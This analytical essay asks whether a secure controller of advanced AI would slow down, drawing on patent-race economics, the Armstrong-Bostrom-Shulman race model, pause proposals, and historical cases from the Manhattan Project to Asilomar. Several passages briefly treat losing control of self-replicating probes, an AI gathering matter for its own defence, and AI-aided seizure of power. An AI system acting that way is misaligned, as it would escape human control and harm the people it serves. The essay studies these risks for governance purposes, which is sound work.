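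The controller would not need extraordinary abilities either. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as the discussion of decisive advantage, summarises Bostrom's idea of a "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Bostrom thinks such a singleton could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only human intelligence. If so, a secure and patient humanity could probably do the same, and the main question is whether it would want to.

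Even if probes required little effort or expense, the dangers that concern Hanson and the supporters of the long reflection would remain. The launch would still be hard to undo, and the government might still lose control of whatever the probes built. The third premise is therefore most convincing as a claim about losing control, and it is weak as a claim about effort or expense if Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering is even roughly right.

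The low resource requirements also mean that indifference cannot prevent expansion for long. If 99% of people had no interest in other galaxies and the rest were free to build what they liked, someone in the remaining 1% would eventually launch a probe. Only a ban that lasted as long as the civilisation could stop this, and people who don't care either way would have little reason to maintain one.

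### Would the majority let a minority go?

A coalition might even find it easy to agree on expansion because most of its members don't want it much. Suppose ten members control everything in reach. Nine have satiable preferences, with satisfaction R/(R + 1) from resources R, and the tenth's satisfaction is linear in resources. They could give one galaxy to each of the nine and the rest to the tenth. Each of the nine would give up less than one part in 100 billion of their possible satisfaction, and the tenth would get nearly 20 billion galaxies.

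*Better Futures* describes this sort of bargain as one route to a very good future. Even if only some people have the right moral view and want to act on it, compromise with everyone else might be enough to reach one. A small altruistic minority could trade things it cares little about, such as land on Earth, for the right to use distant galaxies well.

The nine might reasonably refuse the tenth member's offer. A neighbour with 20 billion galaxies could come back and take what they have, and a promise not to might no longer hold after a million years. People with satiable preferences have a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain, so even a tiny risk of this could outweigh the offer. They would want some way to make the promise binding, perhaps by controlling what the first probes could build.

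MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss threats as an obstacle to such bargains. Someone could threaten to fill a galaxy with suffering unless others met their demands. Compassionate people would be the most vulnerable, because they would care about the victims wherever they were. A coalition that allowed everyone to expand freely would give everyone the means to make such a threat.

The minority that wants to expand need not have good intentions, either. Bostrom says some people might want to speed up the creation of AGI for glory, profit or influence, and that those who take part in a successful launch might receive more than their share of the profit and glory. The desire for glory can give even people who need no more resources a reason to hurry, because only one person can be the first to launch superintelligence or send a ship to another galaxy. This could produce a race among the members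 of a singleton that had no outside rivals. But a desire for glory does not require endless growth, since the first ship to Andromeda would make its sponsor famous even if no second ship followed.

A desire for influence is harder to satisfy, because one person can gain influence only if others lose it. Two ministers who each want more control than the other cannot both get what they want. If new colonies would support whichever minister founded them, both might press for settlement even though neither had any use for the energy.

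Concern for security could favour either expanding or staying at home. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with something to protect might gather matter and build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. A human government could do the same, but it would have to weigh its fear of unknown aliens against its fear of its own colonists. Since it would know that the colonists existed, Hanson's reason for staying at home seems stronger, unless loyal machines could build and run the defences.

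### How many people would pursue the good?

A controller might also expand for moral reasons. On the impersonal view, 20 billion galaxies full of good lives are vastly better than one. Someone who cared about this for its own sake would have an insatiable preference, even if their own needs were modest. The argument therefore depends heavily on how common such people are among future controllers.

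MacAskill does not expect most people to be like this. He observes that self-interest and ordinary moral views both lead people today to care much more about avoiding near-term disasters than about how well the distant future goes. He and Moorhouse argue that the best outcomes are a narrow target. In their view, either most people would have to reach the right moral view and want to act on it, or a smaller group would have to succeed through compromise. They think future people are unlikely to find the target on their own.

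Someone asked to imagine utopia might describe a society like the present one, but without its worst faults and with plenty of everything people now want. MacAskill calls this a "common-sense utopia". He thinks its improvement over today's world might be only a tiny fraction of the further improvement still possible. A controller who had achieved this utopia might feel that the work was finished and stop there.

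This supports the first premise of the argument from weak motivation, but it also makes the prediction less reassuring. If most controllers would be content with a common-sense utopia, they may have no strong wish either to rush into space or to spend the extra time working out how to use space well. Even a thousand years of delay would achieve little if nobody did the thinking meant to justify it.

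## How do rivals change the choice?

A controller of advanced AI with no close rival can delay a launch for years and lose little. A company with the same goals has more reason to hurry if it expects a competitor to overtake it in six months. Since the 1960s, economists have asked a similar question about whether a monopoly that is safe from competition has as much reason to develop new technology as one that is not.

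### The secure monopolist and the threatened one

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a secure monopolist gains less from an innovation than a firm in a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist makes a profit of 10 a year and a new production method would raise it to 15. The monopolist would gain 5, while a firm that makes no profit now but could take over the market with the same method would gain 15. The monopolist gains less because most of its new profit replaces profit it already had. The economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect (Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*).

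Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the market with the new method. If a rival will develop it whenever the monopolist doesn't, and would leave the monopolist with a profit of only 2 instead of 15, then innovating is worth 13 to the monopolist rather than 5. The extra 8 is profit that it would otherwise lose to the rival.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this situation in 1982, and Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) explains their result. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research always wins it. If the newcomer wins but the old method is still good enough to compete with the new one, competition lowers prices and the two firms together make less than a monopolist would. In the example, the newcomer might make 9 and the former monopolist 2, or 11 between them instead of 15. The newcomer would spend at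 most 9 to win the patent, while the monopolist would spend up to 13, the difference between making 15 and making 2. The monopolist therefore wins and keeps its monopoly.

The replacement effect is a commercial version of the argument from weak motivation. A secure controller of AI has less reason to hurry, because a better model would only improve on a position that is already comfortable. If a rival threatens that position, the controller may hurry to keep it, even if it has no use for more money or power.

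The more likely the threat is, the more reason the monopolist has to innovate. If the rival has a probability q of innovating when the monopolist doesn't, innovating is worth 5 + 8q to the monopolist. A project that costs 7 loses money for a secure monopolist, but it becomes worthwhile once q is above 25%.

Other economists soon questioned how general the 1982 result was. Jennifer Reinganum objected that spending more on research does not guarantee success. In her model, discovery depends partly on luck, and the new technology makes the old one worthless. The monopolist then spends less than its challenger, because the challenger may fail and the old profits would continue. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concludes that the monopolist would win the patent less than half the time. Gilbert accepts this for innovations that make the old technology obsolete.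 When the old technology remains a close substitute, he finds plausible cases in which the monopolist spends more than twice as much as the challenger.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the result also depends on patents not being sold. If they can be sold, a newcomer who is better at research always wins the race, and the monopolist can buy the patent afterwards. An AI company might similarly buy a smaller competitor instead of racing it. A government could hardly buy another government's AI programme, so this alternative to racing is probably least available in the most dangerous rivalries.

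A leading AI developer also has nothing like a perfect patent. If its competitor would reach the same capability six months later, being first protects the extra 8 for only six months. Rivalry is a much stronger reason for speed if the first to arrive can stay ahead, perhaps by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A controller who doubts that anyone could gain such an advantage has less reason to fear coming second.

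### Can a leader afford to relax?

A long enough lead might restore some of the freedom of a secure monopolist. Gilbert describes models of patent races in which a firm makes the discovery once it has done a certain amount of research. In these models, a firm that is far enough ahead is sure to win, so its rivals give up and it can carry on as if they did not exist. He compares this to a sailing race, in which the leading boat doesn't need more sail and only has to block the wind of the boats behind. A state with a large lead in AI could similarly hold back its rivals by restricting exports of advanced chips.

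Rivals give up only if they expect the leader to respond whenever they get close. If discovery is uncertain, they have more reason to keep trying, because they might get lucky. Gilbert also reports simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and spends less on research, while the follower spends more to catch up. If a controller relaxes because it is far ahead, its lead may therefore shrink faster than it expected.

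Statistical studies give no simple answer about whether competition speeds up innovation overall. But none of these models includes the possibility that the winner's technology will kill people, which changes the stakes of the race.

### A race in which safety slows you down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

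A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution can raise a team's score by at most 1. If µ is 10, that gain rarely makes up for a lack of skill. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins.

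Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. They begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is somewhat realistic, since a developer may know how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

Imagine that all the teams have chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, because the AI succeeds with probability s either way and the team avoids the loss e from a rival's success. The drawback is that the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

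se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Every team would prefer that all of them be careful. In the two-team example, each team has a 50% chance of winning, and a 50% risk of disaster reduces the value of the race to each from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither gains anything in return, because both have given up the same amount of safety and their chances of winning are unchanged. But a team that took full precautions alone would only make it easier for the other to win.

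### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The risks of disaster below come from their formulas, with enmity set to its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
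| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. A strong team can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, so only weak teams take big risks. For a weak team to win, all the others must be weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

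The effect of knowledge is more surprising, because the risk is always lowest when nobody knows anything. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team will take risks when another is close behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

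s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (an enmity of 1) can reach a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.3, the same leader could take full precautions.

AI developers still have reasons to share some information with one another. If skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, and with the importance of skill (µ) and enmity (e) both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims, and reducing the number of teams through mergers.

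Enmity in this model covers fear as well as ambition, so a controller with satiable preferences may feel it strongly even though it can be comfortable without winning. A government that wants only to be left alone may still think it would be disastrous for a hostile power to have the most advanced AI. It would then cut its precautions as readily as a government that wanted to rule the world.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. In the model, all the teams are also equally hostile, and each chooses its level of safety once, with no chance to pause or negotiate later. Every precaution counts as a handicap, although some safety work makes an AI more reliable and therefore more useful. Still, the formula for the leader shows that a controller's caution can depend on its lead even if its values stay the same.

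### Burning a lead

If its competitors continue at their usual pace, a developer with a twelve-month lead can work exclusively on safety for twelve months before one of them catches up. It could instead advance at half speed for two years, but only half its staff and computers would be free for safety work, so it would do about the same amount. If the competitors saw a chance to win and sped up by half, the developer could work exclusively on safety for only eight months.

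Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the need for more precautions is very clear by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well, perhaps with some encouragement from its government. But each new developer that reaches the same level would also have to agree, so sooner or later somebody will go ahead. Bostrom thinks leads are currently only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead.

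A government moratorium can last longer because it also stops the leader's domestic competitors, but Bostrom sees more ways for it to go wrong. If the government exempted national security, work might move from civilian companies to the armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. The people in charge might also find it easier to seize power with the help of AI. Instead of imposing an outright ban, a government could let developers proceed once they met a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

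An international prohibition could last longest. It would avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium if it covered military projects and inspectors could verify it. But each country would have a reason to cheat, since it could take the lead by continuing in secret while the others stopped. Even a government that wanted the pause might cheat because it expected others to, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Bostrom fears that weak enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states, and that strong enforcement might eventually lead to a worldwide tyranny.

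He also suggests a more modest option. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous capabilities, neither could slow down alone without falling behind. But both could suspend their large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would require far less trust than a permanent treaty, because a country that discovered cheating would have lost only a few months. But it would help less if the remaining safety problems took years to solve.

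### How much delay is worth having?

Greenblatt's Plans A to D sort these situations by how much delay the leading actors will accept. Countries cooperate in Plan A, the US government helps in Plan B, and a leading company uses its own lead to slow down in Plan C. In Plan D, the company may have a similar lead but has little interest in using it that way.

Plans C and D differ in how willing the company is to pause. A competitor's progress limits how long the company can pause, but it doesn't make the company use the time it has. The difference between Plans A and C depends more on how quickly safety work produces results.

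The table below starts with a launch risk of 50%. In the middle column, the risk falls by 10% every year. The last column uses the schedule from Bostrom's model of a pause after AGI, which has rapid early safety progress.

| Time for safety work | Risk with steady progress | Risk with fast early progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Plan C, short lead) | 49% | 41% |
| 9 months (Plan C, long lead) | 46% | 31% |
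| 1 year (Plan B, low end) | 45% | 28% |
| 3 years (Plan B, high end) | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 17% | 19% |

If progress is steady, a company acting alone can achieve very little, and almost all the benefit comes from governments. If progress is fast at first, a nine-month lead brings more than half of the reduction in risk that ten years would. A single careful company would then matter a great deal, provided it still had its lead when AGI arrived and had not used it up on earlier models.

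The fast schedule is only an illustration, and even under it, launching after nine months still carries a 31% risk. A company that believed these numbers would have equally strong reasons to use its lead and to ask governments for more time.

### Misjudging the lead

A controller often has to guess how far behind its rivals are. If it overestimates its lead, it may still be testing when a less careful rival launches, and if it underestimates its lead, it gives up safety work it had time to do.

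Even a small chance of being overtaken can persuade a well-meaning controller to hurry. Suppose its AI has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe and another year of work would reduce this to 18%. The controller believes that a rival would launch at a risk of 50%, and that whoever launches successfully can prevent any later disaster. If there is a probability q that the rival will launch first during the year, the chance of a good outcome from waiting is

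0.82(1 − q) + 0.5q.

Launching now gives 0.8, which is better if q is above about 6%. The controller would then launch at once because of a rival that probably wasn't going to launch that year, and the controller might never find out that it had been three years ahead.

This reasoning depends on the rival being more reckless than the controller. If the rival would also launch at a risk of 18%, the chance of a catastrophe would be the same whoever launched first, and the controller could safely wait. But two careful developers may each believe that the other is reckless. Both would then hurry, and each would take the other's haste as proof of recklessness. Letting outside inspectors see their safety work could help break this cycle, although the race model suggests that revealing how capable their systems are might make matters worse.

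### Rivals inside the building

A controller with no outside competitors may still not be free to go slowly, because its own members may compete with one another. If the monopolist that would raise its profit from 10 to 15 has one division making the present product and another developing its replacement, the head of the second division may get the credit for all 15, even though the company gains only 5. That manager would not share the reason to go slowly that the replacement effect gives the company as a whole.

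The same thing can happen within a government. If the army and a civilian ministry both have AI programmes, each may fear that the other will succeed first and gain control of policy. A president may hurry because an election is approaching, or because a general might use the technology to seize power. A national moratorium that exempts the armed forces could make this worse by stopping only the civilian programme.

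Unlike rival states, rivals within one organisation answer to the same superior, who can inspect both projects and take away their computers. The superior can also change the incentives, for example by promoting a manager who finds a serious fault before launch. So a merger between two racing companies, of the kind that Armstrong and colleagues recommend, could slow the race considerably. It would do much less if the new company kept both teams and promised a bonus to whichever finished first.

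## What have powerful institutions done when they could set their own pace?

Before AI, several governments could set their own pace with a technology because they had a large lead or no rival. Some hurried, some stopped, and some kept the technology out of their own country. Their motives matter as much as the outcome, because a government that stops because it has what it wants may behave very differently from one that stops out of fear.

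| Case | How secure was the lead? | What set the pace? | What changed it? | What do historians dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Very secure once Germany was clearly far behind | The war with Japan and a project close to success | Nothing, until Japan surrendered | Whether Truman also wanted to impress the Soviet Union |
| American nuclear weapons, 1945–50 | A monopoly that officials expected to last into the 1950s | Shortages of staff and material, then the Cold War | Better designs in 1948 and the Soviet test in 1949 | Whether the United States could safely have held back the hydrogen bomb |
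| Apollo after the 1969 landing | Secure, because the Soviet Moon rocket kept failing | A race with a clear finish | Success, expense and other demands on the budget | How much of the decline was due to winning |
| Ming voyages, 1405–33 | Very secure, with no comparable fleet in the Indian Ocean | The emperors' desire for prestige and tribute | New emperors, expense and the Mongol threat | Why the voyages ended and how far China turned inward |
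| Russia, 1825–55 | Fairly secure at home, but weak against foreign powers | Fear of unrest | Defeat in the Crimean War | How strongly the tsar opposed railways |
| Austria, 1815–48 | Fairly secure as long as little changed | Fear of revolution | The revolution of 1848 | How much official opposition slowed industry |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No single leader | Competition between laboratories, then fear of an accident | Agreement on safety rules | Whether the danger was real |

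### Building bombs without a rival

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. No other country was close either. Yet historians usually name only one scientist who left the project on moral grounds, Joseph Rotblat. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that he didn't think his staff had ever worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender.

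There were still reasons to hurry. The United States was fighting Japan, so officials expected more people to die with every week of delay. They had also spent about two billion dollars, which would have been hard to justify to Congress if the war had ended with the bomb unfinished. Some historians think President Truman also wanted to impress the Soviet Union, whose leader he met at Potsdam the day after the test. Others think the wish to end the war quickly is enough to explain what he did.

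An AI developer that starts racing because of one competitor might likewise keep racing after that competitor drops out. By then it will have hired people, spent money and made promises, and it may have found other uses for the technology.

After the war, the United States had a monopoly but built very few bombs at first. The government later declassified these figures:

| End of year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
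|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |

The slow start was mostly due to neglect rather than restraint. Many scientists had gone back to their universities, the reactors that made plutonium were in poor condition, and technicians still assembled each bomb by hand. When officials told Truman in April 1947 how small the stockpile was, none of the bombs was ready for use. In 1948, new designs made better use of scarce plutonium and uranium, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin made war seem more likely. The stockpile nearly quadrupled that year, before the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

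The American government also considered what else to do with its nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have taken over America's nuclear capacity. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for violations. Stalin saw that America and its allies could easily outvote him, and the plan failed.

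American officials badly overestimated their lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949.

The test led to a dispute about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1949, the General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its main use would be to kill enormous numbers of civilians. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. The committee also argued that the existing atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so the United States would not be defenceless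 if it came second.

Truman rejected this advice on 31 January 1950, although the committee had argued that coming second would be tolerable. According to accounts of the meeting, he asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said it could, he decided within minutes to go ahead.

Historians still argue about whether the United States had to hurry to build the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design only in 1955. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited without falling dangerously behind. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since a pause might have been safe for the United States even if it did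 not slow the Soviet Union.

### Stopping after winning

The Apollo programme was a race to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union. In 1962, President Kennedy privately told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space and that the point was to beat the Russians. After Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, a group under Vice President Agnew proposed a space station, a base on the Moon and an expedition to Mars, possibly in the 1980s. President Nixon rejected most of these plans and in 1972 approved only the space shuttle. NASA cancelled one planned Moon landing in January 1970 and two more that September. The last Apollo landing was in December 1972.

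The Soviet Union was in no position to overtake the United States, because all four test launches of its Moon rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The United States had wanted only to be first, and it eased off once it was.

But winning is only part of the explanation. It removed the main argument for a programme that many people already wanted to cut. In most polls of the 1960s, a majority of Americans didn't think the Moon landing was worth the cost. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, fell to about 2.3% by the year of the landing, and was about 1% in 1975. The steepest fall therefore came before the race was won, partly because NASA had finished its most expensive construction and partly because the government needed money for the Vietnam War and social programmes.

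Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. The first carried about 27,000 men, and later ones reached East Africa. No navy in the region could challenge them, and the Portuguese did not arrive in India until 1498. The Yongle emperor suspended the voyages in 1421, and his successor cancelled them in 1424. The next emperor sent one last fleet.

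The fleets brought back envoys, gifts and prestige but probably not enough revenue to pay for themselves. Officials resented the expense and the eunuchs who ran the voyages, and the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449, were a more pressing danger. Historians disagree about which of these mattered most. They also question whether China really abandoned seafaring. The ban on private overseas trade lasted from 1371, decades before the first voyage, until 1567, and many merchants broke it.

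The geographer Jared Diamond argues that one court could end the voyages for all of China, whereas Columbus found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal had turned him down. A singleton could likewise stop a technology everywhere with one decision. But Chinese smugglers kept sailing under a strong central government, so stopping the official fleets was much easier than enforcing a ban on everyone else's ships.

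Apollo and the Ming voyages are the best historical support for the argument from weak motivation, because in both cases a secure leader lost interest. But both programmes were expensive and brought in little income, so they are much weaker evidence about a technology that makes money for whoever controls it.

### Rulers who feared the railway

Some rulers blocked technology that would have made their countries richer. In Austria, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, the finance minister of Tsar Nicholas I opposed railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Both governments feared that factories would create a class of revolutionary workers in the cities.

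A ruler may refuse growth even though a richer country pays more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this by what they call the political replacement effect. New technology may make rival groups richer or upset the arrangements that keep a ruler in power. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost that power, so he may prefer to rule a poorer country.

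In their model, a ruler taxes a fixed share of output and decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace him, which has a cost that varies at random. The ruler's advantage over his challengers is µ, and γ measures how much larger that advantage is if he blocks the technology. His chance of staying in power is

½ + µ if he allows the technology, and

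½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks it,

where anything above 1 counts as certainty and anything below 0 as no chance. The term α − 1 is the extra output that citizens could get by replacing a ruler who blocks the technology with one who allows it. The ruler allows the technology if α times his first chance is at least as large as his second.

Suppose the technology raises output by 20% and γ is 4. The expected incomes below are in units of the ruler's current tax revenue.

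| Ruler's advantage µ | Chance of staying if he blocks | Chance of staying if he allows | Expected income if he blocks | Expected income if he allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A ruler with no advantage allows the technology because the citizens would probably replace him if he blocked it. A ruler who cannot lose power also allows it, because he collects more tax at no risk. Only the ruler in the middle row, who is safe now but would be less safe once the technology was adopted, blocks it.

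The threat of invasion can persuade a ruler to allow the technology. Suppose that he has a 20% chance of losing his country to an invader if he blocks it, and a 4% chance if he allows it. The expected incomes in the middle row become 0.80 if he blocks it and about 0.81 if he allows it, so he narrowly prefers to allow it. Income that depends only on holding power makes him more inclined to block it. If µ is 0.4, he has a 90% chance of keeping power after allowing the technology, and he would normally allow it because his expected income would be 1.08 instead of 1. But if he also receives one unit a year from feudal estates that he would lose along with his throne, his expected income is 2 if he blocks it and 1.98 if he allows it.

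Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the nineteenth century. American politicians faced so much competition that they would have risked losing power by obstructing industry. British landowners were secure enough to tolerate it, as were Prussian landowners once they had allied with the industrialists. The Russian and Austrian elites, who faced less competition than the Americans but were less secure than the British, obstructed industry. They also received large incomes from feudal estates. Russia began building railways on a large scale and freed its serfs after losing the Crimean War, and Austria promoted industry after the revolution of 1848. Japan modernised rapidly after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Russian court had been right to fear industrialisation, because industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905.

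The model gives a plausible mechanism, but it is hard to test against this history. Nobody has measured µ or γ for any of these governments. The Chinese and Ottoman elites look entrenched, yet they often resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson respond that these elites were less secure than they seemed. One piece of evidence for this is that powerful groups deposed the Ottoman Sultan Selim III in 1807 after he tried to reform the army and taxes. But if historians judge a ruler's security partly by whether he blocked new technology, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

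The record in Russia is also less clear than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. They write that the country built only one railway line under Nicholas, but a short line outside St Petersburg opened in 1837 and one from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851. Nicholas approved the Moscow line over his finance minister's objections. In Austria, some economic historians find steady industrial growth from the 1820s onwards, which would mean that the emperor's hostility did less damage.

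In this model, a completely secure ruler never slows down, which is the opposite of what the argument from weak motivation predicts. This is because the model's rulers always want more income, however much they have. A secure emperor who already had enough might instead behave like the Ming court.

The political replacement effect may also slow the public use of AI more than its development. A tsar could not have a railway network without letting his subjects travel on it, but a government that feared what its opponents might do with advanced AI could restrict the models to its own officials and keep improving them just as fast.

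### Holding back for other people's sake

Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974. They had just learned to combine DNA from different species, and some of them worried that bacteria carrying cancer-causing or drug-resistant genes might escape from a laboratory. In July, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

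No laboratory had a secure lead, so this case is about agreement between rivals. Pausing was easier than it would be in AI because only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists mostly knew one another, there was no large industry yet, and the complete halt lasted only about seven months. Critics have questioned whether the scientists were right to worry and whether they were partly trying to prevent stricter laws. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later considered the episode an overreaction.

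The research organisation AI Impacts has looked for larger examples of restraint. It collects cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people or ethical concerns. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses three cases that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

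One of Korzekwa's examples is cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which some countries have banned and others have made very expensive. Korzekwa writes that safety oversight increased the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. His third example is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using them led to between 100,000 and a million deaths, while Korzekwa more cautiously says many thousands.

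Korzekwa attributes much of the delay to social norms and regulators' incentives. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely notice when regulators reject something useful. Scientists can strongly influence a technology early on. In 2006, the prominent climate researcher Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing a paper on cooling the Earth with particles, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Lack of practice can then prolong a delay. Nuclear plants have become more expensive to build since around 1970, partly because companies built fewer of them and learned less.

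The temptation in these cases may not have been strong. A vaccine company could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month earlier, and the health benefits of replacing coal with nuclear power go to the public. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he is unsure whether anyone was giving up a trillion dollars or closer to ten billion. The regulators who refused permission also had little to gain by granting it. A controller of AI might both decide how safe its model is and keep the profits from releasing it, in which case this source of caution would be missing.

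AI Impacts also cannot say how common such restraint is. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a search, through brainstorming, reading and asking other people, for cases in which somebody resisted. Such a search could find twenty cases whether there had been twenty-five temptations or two thousand. The cases in the first table have a similar problem. They are famous because something dramatic happened, and nobody writes much about a government that had a comfortable lead and carried on at its usual speed.

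### Do companies with less competition innovate less?

Economists can avoid some of this problem by studying whole industries. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used data on 311 companies on the London stock market in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, since companies with strong competitors have to keep their prices close to their costs. An industry with no profit margin scored 1, and one with an average margin of 10% scored 0.9.

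"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. In the paper's preferred estimate, innovation peaks at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the median in the data. The fitted curve implies about 36% less innovation at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 31% less at 1%.

Aghion and colleagues explain the shape by the technological gap between competitors. Companies at the same technological level innovate to get ahead of one another, so more competition makes them innovate more. A company that is behind has less reason to innovate when competition is fierce, because catching up would earn it little profit. When competition is weak, more industries consist of evenly matched companies, so the first effect is stronger. As competition increases, more industries have a leader and a laggard, and the second effect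 outweighs the first.

A successful innovation may reduce competition, so a link between the two doesn't show which caused the other. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by using changes in government policy that affected some industries more than others, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and decisions by the British competition authority. The curve stayed almost the same. When they measured innovation by research spending, for which they had far less data, the shape was similar but not statistically significant.

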